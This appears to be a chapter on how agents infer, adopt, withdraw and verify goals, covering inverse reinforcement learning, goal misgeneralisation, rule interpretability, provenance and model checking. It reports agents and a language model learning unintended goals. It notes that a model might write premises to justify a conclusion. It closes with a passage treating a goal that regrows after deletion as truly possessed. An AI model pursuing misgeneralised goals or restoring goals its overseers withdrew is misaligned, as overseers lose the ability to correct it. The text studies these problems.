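When BALI asked no questions, it made far fewer useless moves than the other methods but was barely better at identifying the dish. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from asking roughly two questions per session. Unlike real cooks, the simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds. The researchers ran only three trials with a physical robot, all with members of their own group, and the robot needed 12 to 14 seconds of computation per step.

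### Rewards, machines and formulas

Some behaviour reflects a trade-off more than a single goal. Suppose the clerk walks an extra minute to avoid a crowded lobby, but crosses the lobby when the detour would add three minutes. If she chooses consistently, crossing the lobby bothers her more than one extra minute of walking and less than three. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from behaviour how much weight a person gives to each concern, and expresses this as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. Unlike a copy of her movements, this function lets an agent choose routes in a building with a different layout or find a better route than she took.

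According to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), the earliest methods looked for the reward function under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Most later methods assume that people choose according to the Boltzmann model.

A BDI engine cannot adopt a table of numbers as a goal. Learning a reward machine, the diagram of stages that Yao and colleagues used to track a rover's progress, gives a more readable result. The clerk's round might look like this:

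```
start      --carrying(clerk, post)-->  collected
collected  --at(post, room12)-->       done
```

Yao and colleagues started with written goals, but Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) infer goals from behaviour in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, because writing a reward machine by hand, including the facts it should respond to, can be "a daunting task". Their method uses sequences of raw states and information about how the agent acts, without rewards or event labels. It can also request a longer version of a particular sequence when that would help. They demonstrated it in several grid worlds. Raw states don't come with names such as `collected`, so a person still has to work out what each learned stage means.

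A program can also search for a temporal formula that holds in every successful recording. In the notation introduced earlier, the goal of the clerk's round could be `F at(post, room12)`, meaning that the post eventually reaches room 12. But if she never used the lift in the recordings, `not in(lift) U at(post, room12)` fits them equally well. The second formula makes avoiding the lift part of her goal, so a robot that adopted it would not take the lift even when the corridor was closed.

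### Why behaviour does not settle the goal

Several reward functions can explain the same actions. If a clerk takes the post to room 12 every morning, she may want it to reach that room, or she may want it to reach Jordan, who works there. She may also just want to chat with someone in the room and use the post as an excuse. If Jordan moves to room 15, the second explanation predicts that she will take the post there instead, so watching her in more situations can help distinguish between the explanations.

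Armstrong and Mindermann describe a deeper ambiguity that remains however long the robot watches. Behaviour depends both on what a person wants and on how she turns her wants into actions, and an observer sees only the result. If the clerk drinks coffee every morning, each of these explanations fits:

| How she chooses | What she thinks of coffee |
|---|---|
| She picks what she likes most | She likes it |
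| She picks what she likes least | She dislikes it |
| She follows a habit regardless of what she likes | She is indifferent |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't rule out the last two explanations, absurd as they seem. Adding two minus signs to a program that describes the first explanation, one to her preferences and one to her way of choosing, turns it into a description of the second. The habit explanation is simpler still, because it contains no preferences. Their argument is partly informal, since the length of a description depends on the programming language. Still, it shows that the robot has to begin with some assumption about people, such as that they usually choose what they like. That assumption is safe enough when someone chooses coffee, but less so when someone smokes or an employee follows orders.

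A mistaken assumption about human error can also reverse the estimate. Suppose the clerk is new and has an old floor plan that swaps the labels for rooms 9 and 12. When she wants room 9, she walks towards room 12. Each of her two turns now has probability 0.8 if her goal is room 9 and 0.4 if it is room 12, so the correct estimate for room 12 is 20%. A robot that doesn't know about the floor plan will estimate 80%.

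If she does want room 9, that robot would have done better to ignore her movements and stay at 50%. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same effect in simulations of systematic biases. When a program treated a biased person as making random slips, it could do worse than if it had inferred nothing. A program that knew the type of bias but not its exact strength did better than one that assumed random slips.

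Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person can be more informative than a perfectly rational one, provided the program models the bias correctly. In their driving example, a rational driver merges and stays in lane whether or not she likes speed. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake, while one who doesn't like speed stays in lane, so the program can tell which of them likes speed.

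No model of a person will be exact, so it matters how much a small error in the model affects the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that a slight error can, in the worst case, make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. It also identifies mild conditions on human behaviour under which a small error in the model causes only a small error in the reward. For the most common models, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) determines how much ambiguity about the reward remains and how far a person can depart from the model before the inference fails.

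### Goal misgeneralisation

A similar ambiguity affects agents that learn by trial and error. Their training may reward two goals equally, so an agent may learn the unintended one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021; conference version 2022). Their agents were neural networks with no stored goal to look up, so the researchers had to infer each agent's goal from its behaviour.

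In the platform game CoinRun, an agent earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In another game, an agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only the chests earned rewards. It was trained on levels with too few keys to open all the chests. When it was given levels with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use.

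In goal misgeneralisation, an agent in a new setting keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong target. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this from goal misspecification, in which the developer or user supplies a poor goal. A success rate can hide the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent did so in 55.5%, so the standard agent probably collected most of those coins only because they were on its way.

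Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found the same failure in a language model. They gave it ten worked examples of sums with exactly two unknowns, in which it had to ask for each value before answering. When they told it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" In a simulated 3D world, an agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited them in the wrong order, the agent followed the partner and scored lower than it would have by wandering at random, although it could observe its penalties.

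More varied training often helps. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the error in CoinRun by placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels. In two of the three maze games in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), however, standard training went wrong unless about 10% of levels distinguished the right goal from the wrong one. In the third, about 1% was enough. If the wrong goal fails in only one level in a hundred, an agent that pursues it loses at most 1% of the possible reward, so training puts little pressure on it to change.

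Their remedy is a second program that looks for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, and trains the agent on those. They prove that an ideal version would prevent the problem. The versions they tested usually worked even when distinguishing levels were much rarer, but one did worse than standard training in the game with keys and chests, where it estimated the best possible score badly. The method also requires a reward that remains correct in unusual levels, which people may not have considered when they wrote the reward.

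In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether they could predict which goal an agent will learn. They trained 108 agents to find one or two coloured shapes in mazes, then tested them on 276 pairs of objects. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often. Goals from the first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different target. Shape generally mattered more than colour, but an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line 89% of the time. A rule about which features an agent will follow may therefore not apply in a different experiment.

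Stating the goal in words doesn't entirely remove the problem if a neural network has to interpret the words. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a language model reliably fetched the key it needed to open a door on the way to its goal. When the researchers removed the door, the useless key still influenced the model's route. They suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. A BDI agent would fetch the key only if one of its plans included that step.

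### Asking before adopting a goal

The argument for inferring goals is that people cannot write down everything they want. In one of the household problems used to test CLIPS, a person puts three plates on a table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?" The assistant has to infer that she wants three of each. If she had to specify every detail, she might find it quicker to fetch the cutlery herself. An assistant can also use a person's actions to correct a careless instruction. In one of the gem puzzles, the person asks for one red key but needs two to reach the gem, and CLIPS fetches both.

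The argument for stating goals explicitly is that nobody has agreed to an inferred goal. The clerk's behaviour reflects her habits, her mistakes and her manager's orders as well as her own wishes. Even if the robot identifies her wish correctly, she may not want its help, perhaps because she enjoys the walk. A robot that sees her fetch coffee should conclude that she wants coffee, without adopting the goal of getting coffee for itself.

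A programmer can respect this difference by storing the result of an inference as a belief about the clerk and requiring her consent before it becomes one of the robot's goals. In AgentSpeak, with P for the person and G for the goal, two plans would be enough:

```
+wants(P, G)      <- ask(P, G).
+confirmed(P, G)  <- !G.
```

The kitchen robot of Kirk and colleagues already seeks approval for goals that a language model proposes. The wording of the question matters more with inferred goals, because several explanations may fit what the robot saw. A clerk who cares about the room and one who cares about Jordan would both say yes to "Shall I take the post to room 12?" The answer to "If Jordan moves, should the post go to her new room?" would show which one the clerk cares about. BALI also chooses questions that distinguish between possible goals, but only among dishes that its language model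 has already generated. It assumes that the person wants help.

The robot doesn't always need to ask. In another gem puzzle, the person asks it to unlock a red door when there are two. CLIPS unlocks the one that leads to both of the gems she might want, so the robot can help without knowing which gem she wants. Acting without asking works when one action serves every likely goal, or when a wrong guess is easy to undo. BALI's rule for asking depends on how uncertain the robot is and how recently it last interrupted, but not on how much harm a wrong guess would do. At 80% confidence, the rule would be the same for fetching a tomato and shredding the post. A robot that can do irreversible things therefore also needs a rule that requires more certainty, or the person's explicit approval, before it does them.

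## How much of the agent's reasoning people can read

The two plans that make the delivery robot ask before it takes on an inferred goal are easy to read, and readability is one of the main reasons for building symbolic agents. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) extends this claim to extracted content, arguing that people can understand what such systems learn because the results are logic programs. But "understand" covers several abilities. Someone who inspects the robot might want to:

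- read one rule, for example to say when Plan 1 applies and what it does
- follow one derivation, such as the steps from an open corridor to the belief that parcel 7 will arrive on time
- predict the whole system, including what the robot will do if the lift fails while three orders are waiting
- find out why somebody accepted a rule, and on what evidence

Researchers use "interpretability" for all of these, but an agent can offer one without the others.

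### MYCIN and the tetracycline rule

MYCIN was a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised doctors on infections, using rules that its builders had obtained from physicians. William Clancey joined the project in 1975, and one of the simplest rules puzzled him:

```
if     the patient is less than 8 years old
then   don't prescribe tetracycline
```

William Clancey recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that he understood every word of MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to young children, but not why the rule was correct. The reason is that tetracycline, an antibiotic, deposits in growing bones and can permanently blacken a child's teeth. MYCIN's rules didn't mention either effect.

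The reason behind the rule matters in unusual cases. A doctor who knows it can weigh stained teeth against a dangerous infection that no other available drug would cure, but a program that has only the rule cannot. The reason also helps people catch mistakes. Clancey gave the age limit as seven in a 1993 recollection and as eight in an earlier account. The rule alone doesn't show which number is right, but someone who knew about the teeth could find out at what age the danger ends.

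That earlier account is *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article. Clancey describes an attempt to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules, which seemed promising because MYCIN could already explain its reasoning. When MYCIN prompted the user to say whether a patient was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection, the user could type WHY to see the rule that needed the answer. Typing WHY again led up to the question of whether the patient was taking steroids, and then to which bacteria were causing the meningitis.

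A user could therefore follow a derivation step by step. But MYCIN always interpreted WHY as "which rule needs this, and what does that rule conclude?" It could not explain why a rule was true, or why it asked one question before another. Some of these reasons were implicit in the order of a rule's conditions. One rule tested whether the patient was over 17 before testing for alcoholism, so that MYCIN would not ask about a child's drinking, but the rule did not state this purpose. The order of the questions also depended on the order of the rules, which depended only on when people had entered them.

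When Clancey's team asked the physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians often couldn't, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't reporting conscious steps. The intermediate steps are the same for every patient, so an experienced doctor doesn't need to go through them.

Clancey addressed this by connecting each rule to a familiar process. He wrote a program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the general course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels, multiplies and causes symptoms. For example, the program explained a rule about alcoholism by stating that alcoholics have weak defences and can inhale organisms from the mouth into the lungs. Somebody had to supply this extra knowledge, and there is no natural place to stop, since a full explanation of the tetracycline rule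 soon has to cover chemical bonding.

A written justification can make people feel that they understand a rule without giving them the real reason for it. For example, medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Research has discredited this explanation, although it is still a good way to remember the rule.

Rules learned from data tend to have the opposite problem. The evidence is available, but perhaps no one knows the cause. Erduran's *Machine Learning for Cognitive BDI Agents* describes agents that use past attempts to learn a decision tree for each plan, a branching series of tests that estimates whether the plan will succeed. Suppose the robot's tree predicts that the corridor plan will fail after four o'clock. If the system has kept its records, a programmer can look up every run behind that branch. But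 the records may not show that the cleaners wet the floor at four, so she may not know that the branch is obsolete when they change their hours.

### What `safe` means

A rule may seem clear because of the names in it. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, Drew McDermott (1976) criticised researchers for what he called wishful mnemonics. Envisioning's glossary entry *Wishful Mnemonics* explains the term as giving parts of a program names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL without evidence that they do what the names suggest. The criticism also applies to the vocabulary of BDI agents, since calling an expression in the robot's store a "belief" doesn't show that the robot believes anything in the human sense.

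Suppose the robot enters a room only if it is `safe`, and has these two rules, where D is a distance in metres:

```
safe(R)      if  not blocked(R)
blocked(R)   if  laser(R, D) & D < 1
```

As in Soar, the names make no difference to what the robot does, so these rules are equivalent:

```
g1(R)        if  not g2(R)
g2(R)        if  g3(R, D) & D < 1
```

A reader has to trace `g1` back to the sensor to find out what it means. It means the robot has no laser reading of less than a metre for that room. A room with a wet floor is `safe` by this definition. Every room is also `safe` when the laser is switched off, because the engine then can't derive `blocked` for any of them.

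A word's meaning can also change while its original rule stays the same. If someone adds `safe(R) if approved(caretaker, R)`, `safe` now covers some rooms with obstacles in them, and someone who reads only the original rule will not notice. Clancey observed that additions to a knowledge base tend to broaden its concepts in this way. He at first treated this as a design problem, but by 1993 he considered it inherent in how representations change.

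Good names are still useful because a reader can infer from them what the programmer intended and compare that with the rules. Language models also produce fluent names, but these are less reliable evidence of anyone's intent, as the misnamed water-jug rule showed.

### Concepts without a human name

Programs that learn from examples alone may produce uninformative names. In inductive logic programming (ILP), a learner receives background facts and positive and negative examples, then searches for rules that imply all of the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Some ILP systems also invent predicates, which are words for properties or relations, like `at` or `open`. The learner defines a new predicate when doing so makes the program shorter or easier to find.

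For example, a learner that knows only `father` and `mother` might describe grandparents like this:

```
p(X, Y)      if  p1(X, Z) & p1(Z, Y)
p1(X, Y)     if  father(X, Y)
p1(X, Y)     if  mother(X, Y)
```

Here `p` stands for "grandparent", the concept the learner had to define, and `p1` is an invented predicate that means "parent". Without `p1`, the definition would need four rules, one for each combination of father and mother. For great-grandparents, the same invention reduces eight rules to three. The reader has to work out what an invented predicate means, and in an unfamiliar subject there may be no word for it.

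In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) tested how well people understand such programs. They define a program's comprehensibility as how accurately people can apply it to new cases after studying it briefly. This tests whether people can predict what a system will do, though only for a very small system.

Their first experiment analysed the answers of 78 cognitive science students who had all taken a course in the programming language Prolog. Each student received four short programs about family relations, answered seven questions about each and suggested a name for it. Students who found the right name also answered more questions correctly:

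| Program | Students who named it correctly | Their average score (out of 7) | Average score of those who gave a wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 of 78 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 of 78 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 of 78 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 of 78 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

"Ancestor" was the hardest, probably because its definition refers to itself: an ancestor is a parent, or a parent of an ancestor. Muggleton and colleagues point out that finding the name may not have helped students answer the questions, since working through the questions could also reveal the name. Students who had to think of a name before answering did no better than those who named the program afterwards.

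Students understood the programs better when they used the names `father` and `mother` instead of `q1` and `q2`. Invented predicates did not help in general. The only evidence of a benefit was weak and came from the great-grandparent program, where such predicates save the most rules.

The second experiment used a program that Metagol, an ILP system, had learned. The researchers disguised the grandparent relation as a fictitious chemical property and gave 22 students examples to learn it from. Only one student found the correct rules. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on the questions before seeing Metagol's rules and 5.24 afterwards. A separate group of 21, who saw the rules without first searching for them, averaged 4.33, not significantly different from 5.24.

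The rules clearly helped, but the first score may exaggerate how much. Guessing on the five yes-or-no questions, out of seven in total, would have given an average of 2.5, but many students had probably chosen not to guess. Metagol's four rules were the ones a Prolog teacher might write for "grandparent", so the experiment shows that people with some training can apply a short learned definition, but not that they could apply a long or unusual one.

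### When a correct explanation hurts

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) found in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* that an explanation can also make people worse at a task. Their ILP system, MIPlain, learned to win at noughts and crosses. Trials with university students, schoolchildren and online workers showed no consistent effect, perhaps because many of the adults already played well. The researchers therefore disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players take turns claiming one of nine territories and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The moves and wins correspond exactly to those of noughts and crosses, but the winning lines are harder to see.

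The main analysis covered 58 online workers with middling scores on a first test. All of them practised on positions and learned which moves were correct. Half also received explanations, in words and pictures, based on MIPlain's rules. Then everyone took a second test. In the rules, a "pair" means two of the three territories that a player needs for a win, with the last one still free:

| Moves needed to win | MIPlain's rule in plain English | Effect of the explanation |
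|---|---|---|
| One | Make a move that wins. | No clear effect |
| Two | Move so that you have two pairs and your opponent has none. | Better scores than with practice alone |
| Three | Make exactly one pair, such that after your opponent blocks it you can win in two moves. | Scores fell |

The last two effects were statistically significant. The rule for winning in three moves was correct, but people still played worse after reading the explanation of it. They didn't even have to interpret MIPlain's invented predicates, such as `win_3_4`, because the researchers had translated the rules for them.

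Ai and colleagues account for this with a "cognitive window", meaning that an explanation helps only if it is short enough to learn and applying it takes less mental effort than solving the problem without it. The rule for winning in one move saves no effort. The rule for winning in three moves has seven clauses (single if-then statements) when written out, and people may have remembered only part of it. When the researchers asked participants, including a small group of students, to describe their strategies, none of the 86 descriptions for three-move positions met the standard for high quality.

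The idea is plausible, but three rules from one game are weak evidence for it. The researchers also used the participants' own descriptions to estimate how many clauses people could handle, then used that limit to explain the same participants' scores. The test with students had seven people in one group and two in the other, too few to settle anything.

A later study, *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022), suggests that people can cope with more if they learn it in stages. Its participants, who had no background in programming, were taught merge sort, an efficient sorting method. Those who learned to merge two sorted lists before learning to sort did better than those who learned in the opposite order. Some rediscovered the strategy of dividing the problem into smaller ones, and explanations based on learned rules helped people adapt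 their strategies and perform better.

None of these experiments compared learned rules with hand-written rules of the same length, so they can't show whether who or what wrote the rules affects how well people understand them. The length and arrangement of the rules clearly do affect it. Muggleton and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in which people described a class of cases three times as accurately from independent rules as from an ordered list, where each rule applies only if the earlier ones do not. If seven clauses are too many for most players, nobody will be able to predict XCON's behaviour by reading its thousands of rules. Learned content can reach that scale quickly, as Instructo-Soar's chunks did. For systems this large, people have to rely on test runs or formal proofs about behaviour.

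### Proofs with premises from a language model

A derivation is often easier to check than a whole system, because it uses only a few of the stored expressions. Suppose Sam Cole asks the robot for parcel 7, and the robot hands it over. Its proof trace, the record of the steps behind this decision, looks like this:

```
1  authorised(sam_cole, payroll)       from a language model
2  addressed(parcel7, payroll)         from a label scan
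3  may_collect(P, X) if authorised(P, D) & addressed(X, D)

from a programmer
4  may_collect(sam_cole, parcel7)      follows from 1, 2 and 3
```

A short program can confirm that line 4 follows from the other three, without relying on the language model. It cannot confirm that the premises are true, and extracted premises are often wrong. Even if every premise is true, a proof can still be misleading because of what it leaves out.

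Suppose the model extracted line 1 from an email in which Jordan wrote, "Sam can collect payroll's post while I'm away, except anything confidential." Parcel 7 is confidential. Sam is authorised to collect some of the post, and the logic is valid, but the robot should have kept this parcel. The trace would be the same whether the model missed the exception, treated it as irrelevant, or couldn't express it because the agent's vocabulary had no word for "confidential". It would also be the same if the model had started from the conclusion that Sam should get the parcel and written a premise to support it.

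The more of an agent's content a model supplies, the more of the choices behind the agent's reasoning are missing from the trace. Agiollo and Omicini describe proposals in which generative models help manage beliefs, goals and intentions. In such an agent, a model could also have chosen the goal the proof was meant to serve.

If a clerk had typed line 1, the dispatcher could ask her about it. The dispatcher could ask the model too, but its answer would be newly generated text, which might not describe how it produced line 1. The clerk's answer isn't fully reliable either, as MYCIN's physicians showed, but she may remember the email and can be held responsible for what she typed.

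### What a provenance record can add

Provenance is the record of where a stored expression came from. The sender's name on an AgentSpeak belief is a minimal example. To narrow the gap in Sam's case, the robot would need to store much more about line 1:

| Item | Record for `authorised(sam_cole, payroll)` |
|---|---|
| Source | Jordan's complete email, with its date |
| Passage used | "Sam can collect payroll's post" |
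| Method | The model's version, settings and full prompt |
| Rejected versions | One with an end date, which failed because the vocabulary has no dates |
| Checks | Correct form, known names, no conflict with the store |
| Approval | The dispatcher, at 9.40 on Monday |
| Disagreement | The caretaker asked whether this covered registered post, and the dispatcher said yes |
| Reason for the change | Only Jordan could collect payroll's post before, so parcels piled up when she was away |

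The last two items follow suggestions in Clancey's 1993 article. He had come to think that a rule's justification should record what was wrong with the previous version in practice, rather than claim to prove the rule correct, since people can construct any number of arguments for or against a rule. He also wanted students to learn who had devised a classification of diseases, where experts disagreed about it and how they settled those disagreements.

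With this record, anyone who compares the passage with the complete email will find the missing exception. A programmer could also use the record to test whether the exception influenced the premise, by deleting the exception from the email and running the same prompt again. If the model writes the same premise both times, the exception probably had no influence on it. She would have to repeat the test several times, because a model's answers vary, and she would need the original version of the model, which its developer may have withdrawn.

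Some things would still be missing. The list of rejected versions can't include any the model never wrote, and the record of sources can't show an email the search program failed to retrieve. The approval shows that the dispatcher clicked a button at 9.40, but not that she had read the email. Even a successful experiment reveals only which inputs affected the output, not how the model got from one to the other. If the system asks the model for a reason and stores the answer, that answer may be no better than "bacteria eat glucose".

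Nobody will read such records for thousands of premises. They are most useful after something has gone wrong, when an investigator can trace one bad decision back to a handful of sources.

On the four abilities, hand-written and extracted content compare as follows:

| Ability | Hand-written content | Extracted content |
|---|---|---|
| Read one rule | Usually possible for someone who knows the notation, but names such as `safe` can suggest too much | Possible if the rule is short, but invented predicates need interpreting and a language model's names can mislead |
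| Follow one derivation | Possible if the engine keeps its steps, as MYCIN did | Equally possible, but the trace doesn't show why a model chose some premises and left out others |
| Predict the whole system | Difficult in large systems, where behaviour depends on the order of rules and on how they interact | Difficult for the same reasons, and the agent may add rules faster than people can read them |
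| Find out why somebody accepted a rule | Often impossible, because nobody wrote the reason down and the expert may be unable to give it | Possible in part if the system keeps its examples, sources and checks, but these may not reveal the cause behind a pattern or the model's reason for a premise |

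## Changing, withdrawing and checking goals

A good record of where a goal came from can show a dispatcher that the goal was a mistake. She then has to get it out of a robot that may already be acting on it. Suppose she has ordered parcel 7 to room 12 and learns, while the robot is driving down the corridor, that the parcel is for someone else. By then her single order has left several things behind, and each needs its own treatment:

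| What the order has left behind | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| An intention, Plan 1, whose last step is to put the parcel down | The engine deletes it. |
| The subgoal `!go(corridor, room12)` and Plan 3, stacked on top | The engine deletes them too. |
| A motor command, `drive(corridor)`, in progress | The robot stops where it won't block anyone. |
| Parcel 7 in the gripper | A clean-up plan takes it back to the dock. |
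| A request to another program to unlock room 12 | The robot sends an `unachieve` message. |
| A rule that creates delivery goals for parcels at the dock | The agent records the withdrawal, and the rule checks that record. |

Deleting only the top-level goal can leave all six in place. If an agent keeps its goals in one list and its running plans in another, a badly written routine may remove `delivered(parcel7, room12)` from the first list and leave Plan 1 running. The robot then delivers the parcel, and nobody can tell why from its goals. Basic AgentSpeak has no list of goals, so its engine has to find the intention that serves the goal and delete the whole stack.

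An engine can delete an intention in an instant, but a moving robot takes time to stop. As *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020) points out, BDI languages typically do little to represent actions that take time. GWENDOLEN, for example, has a "wait for" step that suspends an intention until something happens. If the engine deletes the suspended intention while the robot is driving, the program may have no step left that stops the motors. A programmer can write a plan for this:

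```
+withdrawn(delivered(X, R)) : carrying(robot, X)
     <- stop; !go(corridor, dock); put_down(X).
```

The clean-up can itself bring the goal back. Suppose the robot has a goal-proposing rule like those in CANPLAN2, which suggests a delivery for any addressed parcel at the dock. When the robot returns parcel 7, the condition becomes true again and the robot sets off for room 12. The rule needs an exception:

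```
consider  delivered(X, R)
if        at(X, dock) & addressed(X, R) & not withdrawn(delivered(X, R))
```

This works only if every rule describes the goal in the same words. The exception would not block a rule that proposes `at(parcel7, room12)`, even though that goal sends the parcel to the same place. The dispatcher also needs a way to delete the record, or she could never send parcel 7 to room 12 again.

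Changing a goal is a little different from withdrawing one and adding another. If the dispatcher changes a parcel's destination from room 12 to room 15, a full withdrawal would make the robot carry the parcel back to the dock before starting again. If the engine adds the new goal first, the robot briefly has two destinations for one parcel. A proper change keeps the parcel in the gripper and replaces only the part of the plan that depends on the room.

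### Checking every possible run

A withdrawal routine that searches only the agent's intentions can fail to cancel a delivery. At the end of the second cycle, the set of intentions is empty because the delivery is waiting inside the event for `+!go(corridor, room12)`. If the cancellation arrives at that moment, the routine finds nothing to delete and the robot sets off. Testing the routine by cancelling an order during the drive doesn't reveal this fault, because the robot stops as it should.

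Model checking can find such a moment because it examines every run a model allows. The model includes the agent's starting beliefs and goals, its plans, the engine's rules for moving between states, and a description of what can happen around the agent. The checker follows every possible step from each state. If the corridor may be open or closed in each cycle, and a cancellation may or may not arrive, there are four possibilities per cycle and 4⁵ = 1,024 runs of five cycles. With ten such yes-or-no inputs, there would be about a million billion runs. Checkers save work by skipping states they have already visited, but people usually still have to leave details they think don't matter out of the model.

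The programmer must also state what should be true of every run. She might first require that after a withdrawal, the robot eventually stops intending the delivery. The faulty robot would pass, because finishing the delivery also ends the intention. A better property forbids the action:

□ ( B withdrawn(delivered(parcel7, room12)) → □ ¬ A enter(room12) )

B means "the robot believes", A means "the robot carries out", → means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually") are other ways to write the earlier operators G and F. *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017) uses both to state properties of a vehicle's software. The formula means that once the robot believes the dispatcher has withdrawn the delivery, it never enters room 12. This suits a model with one parcel and one order, since the formula would also forbid later deliveries to that room.

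This time the checker finds the fault and returns the run that leads to it, in which the robot picks up the parcel, adopts the subgoal, receives the cancellation, drives and enters. The programmer can then make the routine also search the waiting events, and run the checker again.

According to *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024), the first significant work on model checking BDI programs translated a restricted version of AgentSpeak into Promela, the input language of the general model checker SPIN. *Model Checking AORTA* (2015) notes that a weakness of translation is the need to show that the translated program behaves like the original.

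The alternative is to check the real program. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) explains that a modified version of the software that runs Java programs can take a program through all its possible executions. Java PathFinder works this way, and Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) adapts it to BDI languages. If the agent's environment is also a Java program, AJPF can check the two together. AJPF is part of the MCAPL framework, which, according to *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), accepts a wide range of BDI languages as long as each has an interpreter written in Java.

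### What a pass proves

If the check passes, it proves that no run of the checked program, in the modelled surroundings, breaks the stated property. The proof concerns the agent's decisions more than their effects. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives the example that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location, which for our robot would be ◇ B at(robot, room12). A robot with a faulty position sensor could satisfy this in the wrong room. The same paper suggests translating properties into ordinary language so that people without formal training can judge whether they match the requirements. That might have exposed the mistake in the programmer's first attempt, since a dispatcher would probably object to "the robot eventually stops intending the delivery".

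AJPF checks the program before the agent runs, so it doesn't slow the agent down. But it hasn't checked any rules added to the store afterwards. Suppose a language model adds a rule to deliver any parcel left at the dock for a day. The robot may now enter room 12 after a goal is withdrawn, even though nobody has changed the withdrawal routine.

Some learned parts make checking easier than others. If an image classifier can report only `blocked` or `clear`, the checker can try both answers at every step, and the result will hold no matter how training changes the classifier. The check does not measure how often the classifier is right. A component that writes new rules changes the program itself, so someone has to repeat the check after each change or enforce the guarantee in a part that learning cannot alter. For example, a fixed program between the engine and the motors could reject any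 command that would take parcel 7 into room 12.

### NASA's Remote Agent

In May 1999 NASA tested an agent called Remote Agent on Deep Space 1, a probe tens of millions of kilometres from Earth. The ground team sent it goals instead of a detailed sequence of commands. An onboard planner turned these goals into a flexible schedule of tasks, and an executive program issued the commands to carry them out. A third component, Livingstone, used a symbolic model of the equipment to infer the equipment's state and diagnose failures.

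The test began at 11 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May. Energy Daily's *HAL Gets A Bug In Deep Space* (1999) reports that Remote Agent controlled the spacecraft successfully for nearly a day and resolved a simulated instrument failure. At 7 a.m. on Tuesday the team noticed that Remote Agent hadn't commanded the ion engine to shut down when it should have. Some parts of the software were still running.

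The cause was a deadlock, in which parts of a program wait for signals that will never come. This can happen when a process checks for a signal, finds none, and the signal arrives just before the process starts waiting. The process misses the signal and waits forever. The program may run correctly hundreds of times before a signal arrives in that brief gap, so ordinary testing can miss the error.

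A formal analysis had already found an error of this kind. In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe using SPIN early in development to check the part of the executive that managed parallel tasks. They found five concurrency errors, which are errors in how simultaneous processes interact. One of the errors revealed a major design flaw, and the developers acknowledged that testing would not have found the five. But an error identical to one of them, in another part of the software, later caused the deadlock in space.

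The analysis was therefore correct for the code it covered, but it couldn't rule out errors elsewhere. Extending it would have taken a lot of work, because the researchers had to simplify the program and translate it from Lisp to Promela largely by hand. That experience helped motivate research on tools that fit better into ordinary software development, including Java PathFinder, on which AJPF is built.

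SpaceDaily reported that a small software bug was the probable cause and that the team was considering another run on 21 May to complete the remaining objectives. The experiment eventually achieved its goals. It is a good demonstration of an agent that plans from goals, but it also shows that an explicit goal and a sound plan do not help if the command to stop never reaches the engine.

### Stored, stable and possessed goals

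For the delivery robot, a goal that returns after deletion is a fault. Ben Goertzel, in *Goals That Grow Back*, a post from July 2026, argues that the ability to regrow a goal is what it means for a mind to really have one. He distinguishes three grades:

- A goal is stored if the system contains an expression of it.
- It is stable if the system's deliberate changes to itself cannot carry it away from the goal.
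- It is possessed if the system rebuilds it after damage. When someone deletes the expression, ordinary processes such as inference and memory consolidation produce a roughly equivalent goal, which must again control behaviour.

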